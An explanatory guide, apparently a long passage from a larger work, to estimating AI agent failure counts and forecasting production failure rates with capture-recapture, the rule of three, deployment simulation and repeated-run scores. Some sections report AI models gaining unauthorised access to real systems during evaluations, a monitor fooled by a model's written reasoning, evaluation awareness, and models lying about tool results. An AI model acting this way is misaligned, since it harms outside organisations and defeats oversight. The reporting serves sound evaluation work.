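Suppose that over three months customers complained about 50 severe failures, such as closed accounts that they had wanted to keep. A separate audit of account and payment records found 40, of which 10 were also among the complaints. The auditors had found 10 of the customers' 50, or 20%. If they found 20% of all severe failures, their 40 finds imply a total of 200:

Estimated total = 50 × 40 ÷ 10 = 200

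The two lists together contain 80 different cases (50 + 40 − 10), so about 120 severe failures are on neither.

The estimate rests on only ten shared cases. With seven, it would have been 286, and with 13 it would have been 154. Statisticians often use Chapman's version, which is less biased when the overlap is small. It adds one to each of the three counts, repeats the calculation and subtracts one from the result. This gives 189, with a 95% interval of roughly 110 to 270. The shop can be fairly confident that it has missed dozens of severe failures, but the figure of 120 is imprecise.

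*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four assumptions behind the two-list estimate. The population must stay the same between the searches, the marks must not be lost or misread, the searches must be independent, and every member must have the same chance of being found. The shop can meet the first assumption by drawing both lists from the same three months of cases. For the second, it should use case numbers as the marks rather than the amount and date, because two different $40 refunds on one day would look like the same case. A false match makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

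Entries that aren't failures push the estimate up. If ten of the auditors' 40 finds were correct refunds, the correct calculation is 50 × 30 ÷ 10, or 150. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete and the other contains false entries, the estimate equals the true count divided by the second list's precision, the share of its entries that are genuine. Someone should confirm every case on both lists before comparing them.

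The last two assumptions are the hardest to meet. Some failures are obvious to everybody. A customer whose account has vanished will complain, and an auditor will see the closure in the records. Others, such as a partial refund that is $300 too low on a complicated order, are easy for both to overlook. Suppose there were really 500 severe failures, 100 obvious and 400 subtle, found at these rates:

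| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| In complaints | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| In the audit | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected in both | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The two searches are independent within each group, but the totals are almost the same as the shop's, so the calculation would again give about 200 when the true number is 500. Nearly all the overlap comes from the obvious cases, which makes the auditors look better at finding failures in general than they are.

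The estimate will also be too low if complaints lead the auditors to failures they would otherwise have missed. Suppose six of the ten shared cases reached the auditors' list only because someone had forwarded a complaint. Without them the audit would have found 34 cases, four of them shared, and the estimate would be 50 × 34 ÷ 4, or 425, instead of 200. The auditors should therefore choose their cases without looking at the complaints. But if the shop corrects the records after each complaint, the auditors won't see those failures, so the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

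Public health researchers have the same problem with official registers. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a comparison of Norwegian records, notes that when the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death at work, the doctor who writes the death certificate has probably heard about it too. It adds that two lists can't show whether the assumptions hold. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are dependent requires a third.

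In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method where the right answer was known. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly shutting down the software that carried their logs, then estimated how many actions were missing from every log. A separate ledger held the true number, which was between 316 and 353 per run. The test counted ordinary actions, but the same arithmetic applies to failures.

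Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. With only those two, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Theodoro then added a record of what had changed in the system by the end of the run, which did not depend on the logging software. The interval now contained the truth in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had set aside 23 more runs for technical faults, mostly when the laptop running them had gone to sleep or was on battery power. Counting all of those as misses gives 269 of 300.)

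The shop's nearest equivalent to that record is its bank statement and its list of open accounts. Checking against them doesn't depend on a customer's mood or the agent's own logs, although it won't reveal bad advice. The two searches still need to find some of the same failures. Unit tests and a human reader would be a poor pair for a system like Wu's assistant, where people noticed about 70% of the silent failures and unit tests caught almost none.

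A narrow interval can still miss the true count. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were missing a fifth more of the actions that couldn't appear in the end-state record. The share of intervals containing the true count fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before. If the shop suspects that its two searches tend to find the same cases, it should report the 200 as a probable minimum.

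### When a search finds nothing

Some failures are so rare that a sample may contain none. Suppose no customer has ever reported that the agent revealed someone else's address, and employees read 3,000 random cases without finding an example. The failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, each has a probability of 1 − p of being free of the failure, and the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

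(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and the limit is:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. For 3,000 clean cases, the limit is 1 in 1,000. At the shop's volume, that would allow up to 100 leaked addresses a month. To lower the limit to one a month, employees would have to read 300,000 random cases and find no leaks.

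The rule also gives approximately the number of test runs needed to check the lamp repair, since 3 ÷ 0.02 is 150 and the full calculation gives 149. The approximation is rougher with small samples. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the gate that caught none of 23 defects and got an upper limit of 13% for its sensitivity, while the exact calculation gives 12.2%. If the 3,000 cases had contained one leak, the shop would replace the 3 with 4.74 and get a limit of about 1.6 per 1,000.

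The true rate may be far lower than 1 in 1,000, and the sample is too small to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. The 95% therefore doesn't mean that the true rate is probably close to 1 in 1,000.

The upper limit rises if reviewers miss some leaks. If they would recognise only 80% of leaks, the chance of finding one in any case is 0.8p, and the limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.8 × 3,000), or 1.25 per 1,000. If they would recognise only 20%, it would be 5 per 1,000. If they would recognise none, their review could not set a limit, however many cases they read.

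This limit, too, assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 cases came from 300 customers with ten cases each, and a leak depended on something in a customer's file, the shop would have only about 300 independent observations, and the limit would be 1 in 100.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for comparable incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be working in a sealed simulation, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The runs were evaluations without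 the usual safeguards, so the counts can't be turned into a failure rate for customers' use of the product.

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the incidents, and a count of outside complaints would have been zero.

The July search was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from other evaluations with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Counting that incident, the July search had a *recall* of three out of four. (Recall is another name for sensitivity, usually applied to searches.) Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have found the fourth incident, because it wasn't among them. The rule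 of three is limited in the same way, because it covers only the cases from which the sample was drawn.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

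Finding all four known incidents is much better evidence than the July search provided, but the recall is still uncertain. A search with a recall of only 47% would find all four 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so this result can't rule out a recall that low. Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the wider search, so the search may be better at finding similar incidents than different ones. A capture-recapture estimate would be misleadingly reassuring. The July search found three incidents, the wider search found four, and three were in both, which gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, with none unseen. But that estimate assumes the searches were independent, when both relied on AI to pick out incidents and the second drew on what the first had found.

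Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts works well for finding common failures but poorly for finding rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag and found no incidents, the full set could still contain up to about 470,000 by the rule of three.

Planting known examples tests a search more efficiently. The shop could hide 60 copies of real failures among its logs and run its usual search. If the search found all 60, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 5% for its miss rate, at least for failures like the planted ones. The copies should differ in wording, customer and type of order, or the test will measure only how well the search recognises one pattern.

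Recall also depends on what the reviewer sees. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the transcript of the most worrying incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was possible. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The shop can run the same comparison by grading a batch of known bad refunds twice, once with the agent's explanations and once with only the order, the policy and the payment.

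## Predicting the production failure rate before release

Before releasing a new version of its agent, the online shop's managers want to know how many wrong refunds to expect in the next 100,000 cases. The shop can count and estimate failures only in cases an agent has already handled, and the new version hasn't handled any. Test suite scores are available before release, but they rarely match failure rates in production.

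### Why test scores make poor forecasts

Suppose half the cases in the shop's suite are refund requests on multi-item orders, because those have caused trouble before. An agent that gets 2% of them wrong and everything else right will fail 1% of the suite. In production, only 6,000 of 100,000 cases are requests like these, so the production failure rate will be 0.12%. The shop could correct for this by weighting each kind of case by its share of traffic, but it can't do that for kinds of case that the suite leaves out.

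AI companies deliberately test their models on hard cases. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares failure rates on these prompts with the rates later measured in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 7.2% of the hard prompts about self-harm, but only 5.5 in 100,000 of its production replies were unsafe in that way, a rate about 1,300 times lower. For sexual content, the production rate was about 125 times lower, so no single conversion factor works. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

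Models can also recognise tests, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its worst failures will escape testing and appear only in production, and more tests of the same kind won't find them. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, the copy labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions and requests to write a file called solution.py.

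A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The independent evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to another outlet, Transformer. The shop's test orders probably also contain clues that they are tests, such as a customer called Test User who always spends exactly $100.

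### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's remedy is *deployment simulation*, which uses recent real conversations as the test material. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Evaluators draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discard the rest.
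2. The candidate model writes the next reply. One reply per conversation is enough for now, because simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Evaluators add any new kinds to their list and then freeze the graders, so that the instructions on what to flag can't change later. The share of replies that each grader flags is the forecast.
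5. After the release, evaluators run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

In the broken lamp case, the saved opening would end with the customer's request for a refund. The new version of the agent would then look up the order and choose an amount.

The shop needs frozen graders to tell a change in the agent from a change in the grading. But a frozen grader misses the same kinds of failures before and after release, so the predicted failure rate can match the measured production rate exactly while both are too low. The shop should correct both rates for the grader's errors.

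The replayed conversations seem to lack most of the clues that reveal a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

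Most of the forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, one day before they looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes could not have influenced either set of predictions. However, the final predictions came too late to guide the release decision.

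Hard prompts were available for nine categories of disallowed content. Production rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases on 13 occasions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in extremist content, where every model had no failures on the hard prompts, so they predicted no change. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 and the hard prompts on 16.

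The forecasts were also fairly close to the actual rates. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. This overstates the method's accuracy a little, because the categories range from about one case per 100,000 to several hundred, so forecasts that were always wrong by a factor of two could still rank them in nearly the right order. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

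Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than others, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

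*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low, and the forecast predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, which needs no simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the 9 more stable ones, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

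Five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, and none were too high by that much. The shop should therefore take a predicted rise seriously, since the warning about lying about tools was right, but it should not relax its checks because of a predicted fall. It should also show last month's rate beside every forecast.

Only one success shows that the automated audit can detect new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran the audit on simulated replies, they found that it would have detected the behaviour before that release. Calculator hacking was fairly common by then, so this result is little evidence of whether the audit would detect rare behaviours.

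### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real system or because users have started to ask for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own time in production. This replay used the correct traffic, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared it with the earlier replay, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. Both ran in the same environment, so the difference between them came from the change in traffic.

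The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected. They also found that the two errors sometimes partly cancelled each other, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation is realistic.

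The shop can run the same check without waiting for a release. It replays the current version on that version's own conversations and compares the result with the failure rate it already knows. If the real agent makes 120 wrong multi-item refunds a month and the replay implies 30, the shop should repair the replay before using it on anything new.

Changes in traffic are harder to correct for. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations. But replaying October conversations would still give the shop too low a forecast for December, when holiday orders double the number of multi-item refunds.

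An agent's tools make a faithful replay harder. If the shop replays the lamp conversation a month later, the order records will show that the customer has already received a refund. The new version will rightly decline to pay again, so the test will miss the mistake it was meant to reveal. The shop also can't let the new version use the live payment tool, because its failures would cost real money.

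OpenAI tried to solve this with about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent. A second language model simulated the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of live services. A judge model then saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the tool simulator had none of those aids. The shop's version would be simpler, since it would only need to restore the order records from the day of the conversation and replace the payment tool with one that just records the instruction.

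OpenAI has since used such simulations in its release documents. Its safety report for GPT-6 Astra describes one with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares the two models but does not forecast the rate of misbehaviour in production.

Outside auditors don't have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of these chats, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Public chats can support a rough comparison of general chatbots from different companies, but they are of little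 use for a refund agent because they contain no orders or payment records. A shop launching its first agent would do better to replay old conversations between customers and human staff, although customers may write differently to a machine.

### Multiplying a failure probability by volume

Deployment simulation takes one reply to each of many openings. *Accelerated prompt stress testing*, or APST, takes many replies to each of a few prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 risky prompts to four models, 100 times each at temperature zero. The average share of failed replies is the failure probability, p. Multiplying it by the expected number of queries, Q, gives the forecast:

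Expected failures = Q × p

Two of the models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in a conventional safety test with three runs per prompt, but APST forecast 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,821 for GPT-OSS. APST's 100 runs per prompt can't explain the wider gap by themselves, because three runs should give the same average failure rate, only less precisely. The gap comes partly from scoring. The conventional test gives half marks to a reply that neither helps with a harmful request nor clearly refuses it, while APST counts that reply as a failure.

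The forecast depends heavily on what counts as a failure, so it means little without a stated definition. If only harmful replies count, Gemma's forecast drops from 19,504 to 5,361. GPT-OSS's drops from 7,821 to 1,262, mainly because most of its failures were gibberish.

The multiplication is valid only if the prompts also resemble real traffic. Broadwater's 90 prompts come from a benchmark of risky requests, so the forecast of 19,504 failures for Gemma applies to 100,000 requests like these. If only one in a hundred real requests were like these and the model handled all the others safely, the forecast for 100,000 real requests would be 195 failures.

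Broadwater says that the formula treats each reply as an independent event and warns that failures in a live system may be correlated. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it does change how far a given month can stray from it. Suppose the shop's agent fails in 0.1% of cases, or 100 a month on average. If the failures are independent, nearly every month will have between 80 and 120. If they all come from a server fault that strikes one month in ten, nine months in ten will have none and the other will have 1,000. The average is still 100, but a team staffed for 120 complaints would be overwhelmed in the month of the fault.

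The failure rate also depends on how a request is worded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 25 harmless paraphrases of each of 309 dangerous requests. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Running a single wording 100 times would therefore give a poor estimate of the failure rate across what customers will type, even if the estimate for that wording were precise.

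When the aim is to forecast an average, a fixed budget therefore goes further on new prompts than on repeats. With P prompts and N runs of each, the variance of the estimate is:

Variance = (variance between prompts) ÷ P + (average variance within a prompt) ÷ (P × N)

Suppose 10% of customers' wordings make the agent fail 20% of the time and the rest never do, so the true failure rate is 2%. The shop can test 9,000 replies. If it uses 90 wordings with 100 runs each, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. With 9,000 wordings and one run each, the margin is about 0.3 points. Repeated runs are still the only way to learn whether the same customer would get a different answer on another day, but that is a separate measurement from the overall failure rate.

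### Failures too rare to replay

Replays can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The shop can measure only much more common failures. If it replays 20,000 conversations, a failure that will occur once in 10,000 conversations, or ten times a month, has a 14% chance of not appearing in the replay.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from near misses in the test data. (This is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the Capers Jones who promoted defect removal efficiency.) A prompt can get a safe reply in every test and still have a small probability of a bad one. The researchers estimated that probability for each test prompt, took the ten highest values and extended the trend to larger numbers of prompts. The method comes from *extreme value theory*,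 the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods worse than any on record.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 in 100 have a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a failure probability of 1%. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the logarithm gets a third closer to zero when prompts become ten times rarer. The method assumes that this pattern continues. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a logarithm of about −3.1, which is a failure probability of 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 would have a failure probability of 13%.

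Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They tested deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, but always drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source.

Later tests have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrases to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The test was easy, because the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both.

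In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, and a trend fitted only to ordinary prompts gives no information about them. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

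Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst cases follow the trend more closely, which reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. A shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't do this, but it can at least check how fragile its forecast is. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) includes a test of whether the estimate stays stable when the cut-off for "extreme" changes. If the shop's five highest scores and its twenty highest give very different estimates, it should not publish either.

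Newer methods find rare failures with far fewer runs, but their results apply more narrowly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 runs. They used artificial prompts generated by a mathematical rule, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

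### Scoring the forecast after release

A forecast is useful for error accounting only if the shop writes it down before release and checks it afterwards. The written record should give the agent's version, the definition and grader for each failure type, the forecast with its range, and the period in which the shop will measure the outcome. Williams and colleagues chose days 7 to 21 after GPT-5.4's release. If the shop later changes the prompt, it needs a new forecast.

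The simplest measure of error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of 40 and an outcome of 52 give an error of 1.3 times. To compare two forecasts, Williams and colleagues used a *log score*, which is lower when the forecast made the outcome more likely. For K failures in N cases and a forecast rate of p, it is:

Log score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score if a single failure occurred. The researchers avoid this by adding half a failure to each count and one to the number of cases. If the shop finds no failures in 20,000 replays, its forecast is 0.5 ÷ 20,001, or about 2.5 per 100,000.

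An average log score mostly reflects the common failures. In the GPT-5.4 study, fabricated facts affected the comparison more than any other category, and without that category the simulation would have scored better than the previous rates. The forecast for extremist content was 3.5 times too low but hardly changed the overall score. The shop should therefore score each failure type separately. It should also calculate the scores from the raw counts, because the researchers first copied the earlier rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their own method.

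Suppose the shop replays 20,000 conversations with a new version, releases it and then handles 100,000 cases. All the figures below are per 100,000.

| Failure type | Month before | Forecast and 95% range | Observed | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund on a multi-item order | 120 | 40 (17 to 79) | 52 | Known failure, as forecast |
| False claim that an email has gone out | 60 | 20 (5 to 51) | 310 | Escape: known type, unexpected rate |
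| Account closed without a request | 0 | None seen (0 to 15) | 10 | Escape: new type |

The refund forecast was close, and closer than the previous month's figure of 120. The email forecast was 15 times too low. Its log score was 0.0266, worse than the 0.0236 the shop would have got by assuming no change.

Testers had seen the false email claims before release, so this failure type does not add to the escape share. The shop should still record the excess as an escape, because managers had accepted about 20 such cases, not 310. It should set the rule in advance, for example that any count above the forecast range is an escape, so that nobody can decide afterwards that 310 was roughly what they expected.

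The ten closed accounts are within the rule-of-three limit of 15 per 100,000, but they still count as an escaped failure because no account was closed in testing.

To find out why the email forecast failed, the shop can replay the new version on the conversations customers had with it that month. If the replay gives about 300 false claims, customers have changed what they ask for, and the next forecast should use more recent conversations. If it gives about 20, the fault is probably in the simulated email tool, which may always report success while the real one sometimes fails.

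## Measuring how results vary when the same task is repeated

Suppose the online shop tests two agents on the same ten tasks, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The steady agent always passes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of passing any task on any run. If real cases resembled the tests, both agents would fail 20% of the time in production. The shop could prevent the steady agent's failures by giving its two weak tasks to employees, but this wouldn't work for the erratic agent, which could fail on any task.

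One run of each task may not tell the agents apart, since both will pass about eight. The shop has to repeat the tasks.

### Scores for repeated runs

The usual measure is *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Over five runs, the steady agent scores 0.80 because it always passes eight of its ten tasks. The erratic agent scores 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

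A similar-looking measure, *pass@k*, is the probability of at least one success in k runs. Over five runs, the erratic agent scores 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 0.999, while the steady agent scores 0.80. The measure suits work in which someone can compare several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. It doesn't suit refunds, because the first attempt already sends the money.

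An agent can solve many more tasks at least once than it solves every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer work. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c:

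pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a task passes four runs out of five, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, and the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. For a task that passes half the time, squaring the rate from five runs gives 0.30 on average, while the true value is 0.25. Because k can't be larger than n, five runs can't provide an estimate of pass^10.

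The tester has to do the calculation for each task before averaging. Raising the overall success rate of 80% to the fifth power gives 0.33 for both agents, which is wrong for the steady one.

*Outcome consistency*, which Rabanser and colleagues use, measures whether results agree with each other, regardless of whether they are right:

Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. The steady agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36.

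A small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. If a task is a coin flip, five runs will all agree one time in 16, for a score of 1. They will split four to one five times in 16, for a score of 0.36, and three to two the other ten times, for a score of 0.04. The average is 0.2, although the true consistency is 0. With K runs per task, a correction for this bias is:

Corrected consistency = (K × measured consistency − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

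With five runs, the erratic agent's average score would be 0.488, which the formula corrects to 0.36. The correction works for averages over many tasks but can produce a negative number for a single task.

Rabanser and colleagues report the uncorrected score. They ran every task five times on every model, so the bias doesn't favor any model, but their scale effectively starts at 0.2. A team that ran each of its own tasks 20 times would have a scale starting at 0.05, so it shouldn't compare its score with theirs. It should also use the formula from the conference version of the paper, because an earlier preprint had a calculation error.

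### More runs or more tasks

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the results of both agents have the same total variance, 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. That total has two parts:

Total variance = variance between tasks + average variance within a task

The variance between tasks measures how much success rates differ across tasks. For a task with success rate p, the variance within the task is p(1 − p), which measures how much its results differ across repeat runs.

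| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | >0.999 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Variance between tasks | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance within a task | 0 | 0.16 |

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so differences between runs accounted for 22% of the total variance.

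That split is useful for deciding how to allocate test runs. New tasks usually improve an estimate of average performance more than repeats do, as with the prompts in a pre-release forecast. With the variances above, running 87 tasks five times each gives an average score with a 95% margin of error of 8.2 percentage points. Running each task ten times would narrow the margin only to 8.1 points. Running 435 different tasks once each, the same total number of runs as in the first case, would narrow it to 4.0 points.

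However, a new task costs more than another run of an old one, because an employee has to write it and check the expected answer. Survey statisticians have a formula for this trade-off:

Best number of runs per task = √[(cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run) × (variance within ÷ variance between)]

If a new task costs $100 and a run costs $2, the answer is √(50 × 0.28), or about four.

Running each task more times is more useful than adding tasks when the shop wants to measure performance on the tasks it already has, such as whether a new prompt does better on the regression suite. Both prompts run on the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. With 87 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.040, the margin of error for the difference between two prompts is 5.9 points after one run of each task and 2.7 after five.

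The shop can also compare the prompts task by task using McNemar's test, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do. Suppose it runs 100 tasks three times with each prompt. With the new prompt, 18 tasks that used to fail at least once now pass all three times, and 6 do the reverse. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum, (18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6), or 6. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the new prompt is probably more reliable. The other 76 tasks don't enter the calculation. Wilcoxon's test uses the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two.

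Rerunning only the tests that failed would be misleading. If 20 tests each pass half the time, about ten will fail on a given day, and about five of those ten will pass the next day even if the new prompt does nothing. Sediqin and colleagues found the same shift toward the average. Among tasks with unstable results, those recorded as passes scored lower when the agent repeated them, and those recorded as failures scored higher. These changes nearly cancelled out over all tasks, so they were not visible in the average score.

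### Why identical runs differ

Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary with the number of requests the server processes together, because this batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and so how they are rounded. A machine that kept only four digits would calculate 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 1,000, because it would round away each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1,001.

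A language model adds thousands of numbers to score each possible next word. Rabanser and colleagues mention that, besides batching, the way graphics chips schedule parallel calculations can make tiny differences to these scores. Those differences can decide between two words with almost equal scores. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so the texts from repeated runs then diverge. In an agent, one changed word can lead to a different search, with different results and a different next step.

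Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could. Some models don't let users choose the temperature, so the researchers had to leave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at their providers' defaults.

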